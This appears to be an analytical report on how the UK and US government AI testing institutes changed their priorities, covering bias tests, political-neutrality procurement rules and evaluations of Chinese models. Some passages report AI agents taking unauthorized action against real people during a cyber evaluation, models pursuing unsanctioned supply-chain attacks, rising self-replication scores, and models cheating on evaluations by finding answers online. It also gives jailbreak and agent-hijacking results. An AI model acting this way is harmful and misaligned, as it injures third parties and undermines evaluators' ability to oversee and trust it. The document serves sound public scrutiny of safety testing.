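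That zero is weak evidence, though, because it comes from only 25 posts. If the institute wrote about bias in one post out of 25 on average, and posts were independent, the chance of finding none in 25 would be 0.96^25, or about 36%. The chance of finding none in 72 would be about 5%, so the second zero is harder to attribute to chance. A broader post may also cover a bias test. One from February 2024 describes the institute's "recent demonstrations" in general terms, and these could have included such a test.

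The table also supports the critics. The institute grew, and every subject except bias gained posts. Its work covered fraud, sycophancy and the effect of AI on office productivity. Without the minister's instruction it might have studied discrimination too, but a count of published work cannot show which projects were never started.

Other social research continued. Posts on society and on influence over people made up 2 of the 25 before the change and 8 of the 72 after it, a slightly larger share. In September 2025 the institute published a study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, one of the two social harms the government had named in 2023. In December it described large experiments, published in Science, on how AI models persuade people. Meyer's report that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks" turned out to be wrong, at least for these risks.

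The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Bias is not one of the six. Societal resilience, which was new that year, includes risks such as over-reliance on AI, shocks to the labour market and the mass spread of AI-made content. The institute therefore added a social subject three months after it put "security" in its name.

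According to the agenda, the institute favors risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make worse, and that a government body is well placed to reduce. Bias would do poorly on the second criterion, since much simpler systems also discriminate, so a tester could have left bias out for nonpolitical reasons. But the institute also says it adjusts its program to "government and international priorities", which makes it hard to separate its criteria from its minister's wishes.

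The criminal misuse team is the clearest example of a new priority changing the tests. With other parts of government, the institute wrote requests for technical help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing. It reworded and repeated these requests to make a large set, ran them on several models, and had a language model grade each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The institute acknowledged that the method used only text and a single attempt, and that it measured whether a model complied, not whether a criminal would have gained much. By early 2026 the institute had also published a framework for measuring how far models help with fraud and cybercrime.

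### Loss of control after the renaming

Loss of control became the institute's largest published subject, although Meyer had also written that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI "running amok". The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which draws on two years of tests, found that models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% to 60%. The report also covers cyber, biology and chemistry, safeguards and human influence, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

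In May 2026 the AI Security Institute published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report based partly on 25 expert interviews. It examines how people now audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents, and how these methods could stop working as models improve. In September the institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

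The institute had to take on some of this work because of what happened in its own tests. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute disclosed the incident, and in October it published an analysis of why one of the models, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack.

Models became much better at acting on their own between 2024 and 2026, and a body still called the AI Safety Institute would surely have studied that too, so the new name doesn't explain this growth. The boundary between subjects is also a matter of judgment. The table puts a post about models that cheat on cyber tests under loss of control, but it could reasonably go under cyber.

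The number of posts also doesn't measure effort. One of the 72, the AI Security Institute's *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025), announces ten papers but counts the same as a short note about a partnership. The low figure for biology and chemistry is especially unreliable because the institute, in its agenda, names dual-use science as a risk area but deliberately gives no details of that work, and says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and aims. The count covers only what the institute chose to talk about, so it can't show how many hours staff spent on each risk or what they found but didn't publish.

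### Law, money and secrecy

Kyle narrowed the institute's remit through a speech, a written statement and a letter, without passing a law, so a later minister could widen or narrow it in the same way. According to media reports cited by the Tony Blair Institute, the government had once planned a bill to make the AI Security Institute an arm's-length body, but it remains inside government. Its official government page now lists it under the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, although its own website still lists it under the science department.

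The institute is not a regulator and has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that it relies on the goodwill of the leading laboratories. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this among ten gaps in Britain's defenses. Companies may have as much influence over the institute's agenda as ministers do, because a developer that disliked a line of testing could withhold its next model from the institute.

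The institute is larger and better funded than its American counterpart. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star, puts its staff at roughly 100 and its government backing at £360 million, but does not give the period the money covers. The change of priorities is visible in the outside research the institute funds. The first fund created under the new name offered grants of up to £200,000 for protecting critical industries, preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The October 2024 call had offered the same maximum for work on wider, "systemic" risks. The institute still honored that call after the renaming, and named 20 winners in April 2025.

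The institute released its findings on Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, six days after the company announced the model. But The Star reports that the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. When its red team got a chatbot to produce instructions for making anthrax in front of reporters, the newspaper agreed not to name the system. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the public could not tell which company's chatbot was involved. In September 2026 Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that the institute had gone almost two months without confirming the committee's request for a meeting.

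On November 29, 2026, the institute's directors sent the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They warned that they believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read the passage to a parliamentary committee the next day and promised to publish the letter, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). This is an encouraging sign of openness, but it is a weak test of independence. A finding that embarrassed Burnham would be a better test, because this warning helped his case for putting AI at the top of Britain's agenda for the G20, which he had already said he would do.

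### The network drops "safety" too

The international network of government AI testing bodies has also dropped "safety" from its name. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and UK AISI still called it the "Network of AISIs" in May 2025. By February 2026 it was the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The old name no longer suited Britain or the United States, which had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, though that may not be why the members changed it.

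The network's new name refers to methods and mentions no danger. Governments that disagree about which risks matter can still agree on how to run a test, and the network's meetings in 2026 dealt largely with good practice in evaluation. A joint exercise that UK AISI reported in July 2025 went further and tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Neither the British nor the US government had dropped any of these subjects.

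## Testing chatbots for political bias after the 2025 "woke AI" order

On July 23, 2025, five months after Britain took bias off its AI testing institute's agenda, Donald Trump signed an order addressing political bias in the AI models the American government buys. Executive Order 14319 allows federal agencies to buy only large language models whose developers follow two "Unbiased AI Principles" (Federal Register, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, 2025).

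The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

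Trump gave three examples of the problem. One model had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when asked for pictures of them. Another had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third had told a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Trump didn't name the models, and two of the examples concern pictures, although the order is about models that write text. Still, the examples are specific enough to dispute, unlike the general reasons the White House gave for changing NIST's risk framework.

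The order is looser than its title suggests. It forbids only intentional slant, and a tester who finds slanted answers usually can't tell whether the developer intended them. Vendors can also meet the neutrality principle through disclosure, such as handing over their evaluations or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). In principle, a company could sell the government a slanted model if it documented the slant. But a vendor that breaks its contract terms and doesn't fix the problem risks losing the contract and having to pay for the model's removal.

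### What vendors have to show

The White House budget office issued its instructions on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the office's director, Russell Vought (2025), told agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. A vendor can supply all four without testing its model for political bias.

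Vought also set out a second tier for agencies that want more assurance. They may ask whether the vendor uses red-teaming to guard against biased answers, request the results and methods of its bias tests, and ask what it changed to comply with foreign regulations. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The memo lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

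Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies buy through, went further than the memo on independent testing. The March 2026 draft of its contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), would let the government test a vendor's system at any time with its own benchmarks, without disclosing the questions or methods. Secrecy stops vendors from training their models to pass, but secret scoring criteria would also hide what officials count as ideology and make it hard for a failing vendor to show that the test was unfair.

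Officials then softened the wording. Vought's version of the neutrality principle omitted the words "such as DEI". GSA restored them in March. It removed them again in June but kept the unannounced tests, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. The June draft still drew more than 75 comments. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) quotes a contractors' coalition objecting that companies reselling someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

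The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. It covers chatbots, AI agents and office software that has a language model as a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It no longer bans partisan judgments. Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually and put accuracy first, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase it has kept since March, and can now suspend a model at any time.

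The Pentagon followed on October 20 with templates for its buyers. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but that each part of the department can fit the contract language to the risk of the purchase. Agencies must now address political bias whenever they buy a language model, but how closely they test for it depends on the buyer.

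### How testers measure political bias

An older method gives the model a multiple-choice political questionnaire and plots its answers on a chart. OpenAI objects that such tests cover only a narrow slice of everyday use, because people rarely ask a chatbot to tick boxes about its beliefs. Newer tests examine how a model treats people who approach the same subject from different sides. The version that Anthropic uses, called paired prompts, works like this:

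1. Testers choose a disputed topic and write two matching requests, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay defending the Republican alternative.
2. They give the model each request separately and collect the two answers.
3. A second model, the grader, compares the answers using written criteria. For even-handedness, it checks whether both answers are equally helpful, deep and well supported. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
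4. The grader also records whether each answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refused the request.
5. Testers average the results over all pairs, then have a different grader score a sample to see whether the choice of grader matters.

Using a model as the grader makes scoring thousands of answers affordable. It also moves the hard political judgments into the grader's instructions. OpenAI, for instance, instructs its grader to penalize one-sided coverage where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist".

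Even-handedness can also conflict with truth. Suppose a tester makes paired requests, one for research showing that childhood vaccines cause autism and one for research showing that they don't. An honest model will produce much stronger evidence for the second, and a grader looking for equal support may mark it down. Trump's two principles conflict in the same way wherever the evidence favors one party's position.

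### The OpenAI and Anthropic tests

In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published on October 9, 2025, OpenAI tested its own models with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. Each topic had a neutral question, plus a calmer and an emotionally charged one from both the left and the right. On immigration, the neutral question asks about the role of the border, while the charged conservative one describes immigration as an invasion and asks for the military.

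A version of GPT-5 then scored each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Among the older models, o3 and GPT-4o had the worst scores, at 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI had written as a standard of objectivity scored above zero. Strongly worded liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones did. That fits the complaint that chatbots lean left, but it could also be because the liberal questions were more provocative.

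OpenAI also estimated from real traffic that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. This figure understates how often political answers show such signs, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, for example, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. A rate of 0.01% would also mean 100,000 biased answers in every billion.

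Five weeks later, Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which describes a test of six models from five companies. The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts covering nine kinds of task and 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader.

| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledges opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | 31% or less | 9% or less |
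| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 31% or less | 9% or less |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | 31% | 9% |

The order of the top four models means little. If each of the 1,350 pairs is a pass or a fail and all are independent, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points either way. But the pairs cover only 150 topics, and a model that is lopsided on abortion in an essay will probably be lopsided on it in a story too. If all the pairs on a topic passed or failed together, the margin would be about 3.5 points, more than the gap between first and fourth place.

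Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness for 92% of the samples they both graded. Human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise, so the models are more consistent than people, though they could still share a bias. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on how strictly the grader treats such evasion.

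GPT-5's 89% is hard to compare with Claude's scores because Anthropic ran Claude with its latest system prompt, which includes instructions to be balanced on politics, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results. It also designed the test, built the main grader and made two of the six models tested, but it published the prompts and grading instructions so that others could rerun the test.

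By April 2026, scores on the test were close to the maximum. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, almost the same as their predecessors. Anthropic also tested whether its models would help with election misinformation and, for the first time, whether they could run a political influence campaign on their own. With the safeguards removed, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks. So at least one developer was still testing for disinformation nine months after the White House told NIST to stop mentioning misinformation.

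### Whether the order prompted the tests

Both companies published within four months of the order, and Fortune (2025) presented Anthropic's release in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI". At the signing, Trump encouraged "all American companies" to reject what he called "poisonous Marxism", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Companies hoping to sell to the government had an obvious reason to show that their models were neutral.

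Neither company mentions the order in its report, though, and Anthropic had started before it. Anthropic had trained Claude to avoid partisan stances since early 2024, and had reported a manual version of its bias test with each new model since February 2025. It said it aimed to treat opposing viewpoints fairly, as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) also reports. It is less clear when OpenAI started. It called its test the result of a "months-long effort" that built on an update from July, the month of the order. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes several months of feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum.

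The order therefore can't have started Anthropic's work, and may not have started OpenAI's. It could have affected when the companies published and how prominently, but only their internal records would show that. The companies' work may also have influenced the government. Four weeks after Anthropic described its paired prompts, Vought gave "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as his example of a method that agencies could ask vendors about, though he didn't say where he got it.

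### The dispute over neutrality

Supporters of the order have a good case for testing chatbots for political slant. Trump argued that Americans of all ages will use AI to learn and follow the news, so a slant built into a few popular models could reach more people than any newspaper does. Government testers had mostly ignored the problem, and NIST's 2024 list of risks had no entry for a model that favors one party's opinions.

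Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors, who asked people to judge how chatbots discuss contentious topics. Both Democrats and Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. Many of the models could give more neutral answers when told to, and more users trusted those answers.

Hall's method measures something different from paired prompts. It asks the public to judge slant, which avoids relying on a company's grader, but readers may mark an accurate answer as slanted if the facts favor one side. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, it might write equally good essays for both parties but lean left when someone asks an ordinary question about wages or policing. Anthropic warns that other measures of bias might give quite different results, and that there is no agreed definition of political bias.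 Testers can detect large differences in how a model treats the two sides fairly reliably, but none of these methods can locate the political center from which to measure a lean.

Critics think the order defines the political center to suit the administration. DEI is the only dogma Trump named, and his definition of it covers "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are subjects of research as well as political slogans. A vendor could reasonably worry that an accurate summary of studies on hiring discrimination would count as ideology. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who wants the government to test models for bias but fears that "unsolicited ideological content" could become code for whatever officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, said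 the final GSA clause left less room for "political weaponization" than the drafts did, but still left some. Not all the critics were opponents of the president. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argued that the March draft would undermine Trump's own AI policy.

Supporters can answer that the order applies only to what the government buys, and that Trump wrote that Washington should be "hesitant to regulate" private models. A vendor could give federal customers a special system prompt and leave its public chatbot alone. But maintaining two versions with different political behavior costs money, and comparisons between them could embarrass the company, so some companies may prefer to adjust the model for everyone.

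The published tests would probably miss such an adjustment. A paired-prompt grader compares a model's two answers with each other, not with a fixed record of the model's earlier answers. If a developer made its model vaguer about discrimination for users on both sides, the even-handedness score could stay at 95%. To catch the change, a tester would have to ask successive versions of the model the same factual questions and compare the answers with the evidence.

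## The US government's tests of Chinese models

On September 30, 2025, two months after Trump signed the order on "woke" AI, CAISI released an evaluation that included political tests of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose open-weight models had spread quickly that year. The AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

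The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. When CAISI tested agent hijacking in a simulated environment, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, was on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow the attacker's instructions. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique to get past the models' refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. On political questions, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

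A ratio such as 12 to 1 doesn't show how common the problem is. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that in one hijacking test, R1 tried to pass on a user's two-factor login codes in 37% of attempts, compared with 4% for American models. The difference is large, but even 4% is far too high for an agent that reads someone's email.

Even if all these numbers are right, the message depends on which models CAISI compares. That December, CAISI repeated eight of the capability scores in a table. GPT-5 beats V3.1 on all eight, but V3.1 beats gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on six and loses only on the two cyber tests. A company that wants to run a model on its own computers can't choose GPT-5, so the comparison with gpt-oss is more useful to it. The same measurements would have supported a headline saying that a Chinese open-weight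 model had overtaken an American one.

### The later reports

CAISI reported on four more Chinese models by the end of July 2026, the last of them jointly with the UK AISI. CAISI didn't run the same tests each time.

| Chinese models tested | Published | Capabilities | Cost | Hijacking | Safeguards against misuse | Party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 30, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
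| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 12, 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 1, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 17, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 | July 23, 2026 | Cyber only | No | No | Cyber only | No |

Kimi K2 Thinking comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese rival of DeepSeek. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It trailed GPT-5 by a wide margin on both cyber tests and had the highest score of the seven models in the table on one of the two mathematics tests. CAISI also noted that few people had adopted it. A month after its release, it had only a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same age.

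The results for GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, were mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when testers tried public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten technical tasks that involved building working attacks on software and stated no malicious purpose. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models but many more than the American ones. CAISI also tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it, and none succeeded. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models, though CAISI ran that test on only one kind of attack and called the model "potentially more robust".

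CAISI kept publishing about Chinese models after June 2026, whatever happened to its other results. Its GLM-5.2 assessment is dated July 8, 2026, but gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17 because CAISI completed the work on the first date and released it on the second, according to the report's web page (CAISI, 2026). The Kimi K3 report followed six days after that release. NIST's news list also has an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14.

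### How CAISI turns scores into months

CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier. To get this number, the center used item response theory, a method that examiners developed to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. Here the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model solves the task with probability

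p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fitted a formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Under the formula, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and scaled the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten.

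V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, with a margin of error of 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

CAISI converts points into months by finding when American models reached the same level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also draws a trend line through each country's leading models, and the American line runs roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

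The choice of benchmarks matters much more than the statistical error in V4 Pro's score. If American models gained about 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 a month, an error of 28 points equals about two weeks of progress. But on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

DeepSeek had an obvious reason to choose flattering tests. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, which guards well against picking ones that make a model look bad, but the list still reflects judgments about what matters. V4 Pro scored 90% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 91% for Opus 4.6, and it beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. It fell well behind on abstract puzzles, translating software between programming languages, and hacking challenges. If CAISI had given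 science and mathematics more weight, it would probably have found a shorter lag.

The lag also changed quickly. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6 from February 2026. Those dates imply a lag of six months overall and four in cyber. On July 20, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the Swedish report *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in* (Stenlund, 2026) put Chinese developers four months behind. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which measured the gap as a percentage of performance. That gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months.

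These estimates use different methods, and a percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores rise, but they are broadly compatible with CAISI's. Two much stronger Chinese models came out between the eight-month estimate in May and the four-month estimate in July, so the two don't appear to contradict each other. The other estimates give no sign that CAISI exaggerated the lag, but its eight-month figure is an old estimate for one model, not the current gap between China and America.

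### Private benchmarks

CAISI keeps some of its tests secret, so outsiders can't rerun them, and skeptics in other countries have to trust the US government about the results. Its reason is that public questions may have been in a model's training data, and V4 Pro did look better on the tests its developer had picked.

The evidence for the capability lag extends beyond CAISI's secret tests. V4 Pro also did poorly on the hacking challenges, which are public, and on the abstract puzzles, which belong to a private foundation. CAISI tried to get good scores out of the Chinese models. It used the settings the developers recommended and reproduced some of their published results to check for errors. In mathematics, it gave GLM-5.2 a special prompt from Z.ai, and the model scored 5% to 10% lower without it.

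The findings on safeguards are harder to check. The set of malicious cyber requests contains only 30 questions, so one answer moves the score by more than three percentage points. Both that set and the biology set are private. Publishing the biology questions would be irresponsible, so outsiders will probably never be able to repeat that test exactly.

The safeguards comparison also mixes the effect of a model's country of origin with the effect of how it was deployed. CAISI tested the American models through cloud services, with the extra filters that ordinary customers get. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added filters, because that is how they would work for someone who downloaded them. Both choices are reasonable, but the assessment's description of these tests names no American open-weight model, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from the country and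 how much from comparing a filtered service with a downloaded model. CAISI warns that the Chinese companies' own services might give different results.

### Which models count in a comparison of costs

NIST's announcement in September 2025 listed cost among the areas where DeepSeek lagged, which surprised people who knew DeepSeek mainly for its low prices. NIST found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 to reach a similar level on 13 benchmarks. The American model was GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*. The cost comparison left out the other three American models, including GPT-5 and Opus 4, which had supplied much of the evidence that American models were more capable.

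NIST used different American models to support different claims. It used the strongest ones, including GPT-5, to show that America led on performance, but it used GPT-5 mini, which is cheaper and less capable than GPT-5, to show that America led on cost.

This choice makes sense for a buyer who needs V3.1's level of performance, wants the cheapest way to get it, and has no use for a more expensive model's extra abilities. CAISI explained this reasoning more fully for V4 Pro. It excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public tests or cost significantly more per token, the small unit of text by which developers set prices, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This rule tends to help the American side because it compares V4 Pro with the cheapest American model that performs well enough.

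CAISI still reported V4 Pro as more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. That finding is the best evidence that CAISI doesn't decide in advance which country should win. A wider comparison favors DeepSeek by much more. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) cites a research firm that found a version of V4 to be over 100 times cheaper to run on benchmark tests than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The firm compared well-known models regardless of ability, so its result and CAISI's can both be right.

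### Who decides what is a Party narrative

CAISI's most political test is its measure of Communist Party narratives. Someone had to write the questions, list the Party's claims about them, and decide which claims were misleading. NIST announced the result in September without naming the people who made these judgments, but CAISI describes its method in the full technical report.

In December the center changed the measure for Kimi K2 Thinking. It expanded the set of questions and claims and reported a "CCP alignment score", the average share of the Party's talking points that a model agrees with in an answer. It warned readers not to compare the new scores with those in the September report. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, about the same as R1-0528, and 7% in English. GPT-5 was the only American model in the comparison.

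CAISI also calls this a measure of "censorship", a term that doesn't distinguish refusing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre from falsely denying that it happened. Users will notice a refusal but may believe a denial.

An independent test by the evaluation company Vals AI largely supports CAISI's finding but complicates it. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models. The test defined a pro-China lean to include agreeing with official positions and describing the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Because the definition states its viewpoint, readers who reject that perspective can at least see where they disagree.

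Chinese models favored Beijing more when asked in Chinese than in English, as CAISI had found with Kimi K2 Thinking. American models tended to do the same, though the difference was smaller. Some Chinese models criticized their government. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. Apart from DeepSeek's latest model, recent Chinese models rarely refused to answer, and more often endorsed the official position. The results also changed, sometimes substantially, when Ozerov forced the models to answer yes or no, and the models then reasoned more about what the tester expected. A single score for a model's politics therefore depends a good deal on the language and format of the questions.

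People have also overstated the findings. In August 2026, a former American diplomat wrote in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI had found alignment with the Party "deepening with every new Chinese model" in Chinese, English and other languages. CAISI's reports don't support this. CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as relatively uncensored in English, and the three reports it published from May to July 2026 contain no narrative scores.

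The same article includes better evidence that the problem is real, from two findings that don't rely on an American official's list of misleading claims. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states. The security firm CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

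### The secretary's version

The most openly political part of the September release was the quotation from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He credited Trump's plan, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates", and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested only three models, all from one Chinese company, so its results can't show whether relying on a French or Korean model, or even one from another Chinese developer, is dangerous.

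The rest of the announcement was worded more carefully and described DeepSeek's shortcomings as something that "may" pose a risk, but a busy reader would probably remember the secretary's version. Axios quoted Representative Darin LaHood, a Republican, who hoped the report would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. It is normal for lawmakers to use test results this way, and it doesn't show that anyone adjusted the tests to suit them.

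The later announcements had plainer titles and did not quote the secretary. The idea of American dominance also fits poorly with later findings by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). In November 2026, the committee found that Americans were adopting Chinese models for their cost, customization and near-frontier performance, and that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance users wanted.

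Political leaders may have influenced the timing of the first results more than their content. The former diplomat writes in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, and that the results then "languish[ed]" for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated. If this is right, officials delayed findings that would have supported their own argument against Chinese AI. Indecision explains the delay better than a plan to embarrass China does, but the delay also means that CAISI's staff could not publish when they were ready.

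### American models on their own account

Within each comparison, CAISI mostly gives the two countries' models the same questions and scores them the same way, but it uses the American models as a baseline. After a jailbreak, the American models answered 8% of the malicious requests, compared with 94% for DeepSeek. CAISI's announcement presents the 8% as a success, while a report about American models could present it as a weakness.

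CAISI has published a few such findings. For its January 2025 post on agent hijacking, it tested agents running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a later post on cheating in evaluations, CAISI reported that GPT-5 had found solutions to hacking challenges online in three cases and OpenAI's o3 in one. It found no such cases among the other models it checked on that benchmark, including DeepSeek's R1 and R1-0528. NIST's news list also includes two pre-release model tests that CAISI, under its old name, ran jointly with Britain's institute.

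The list shows no report since the renaming in June 2025 that is mainly about an American model's capabilities, its resistance to jailbreaking, its cost or its political narratives. It isn't a complete record, since it leaves out the report on Kimi K2 Thinking. Still, the pattern is fairly clear:

| Measure | Chinese models | American models on their own account |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | All five reports to July 2026 | Two joint tests before June 2025 |
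| Agent hijacking | DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, January 2025 |
| Resistance to jailbreaking | DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 | No report listed since June 2025 |
| Cost | DeepSeek, twice | None listed; used for comparison |
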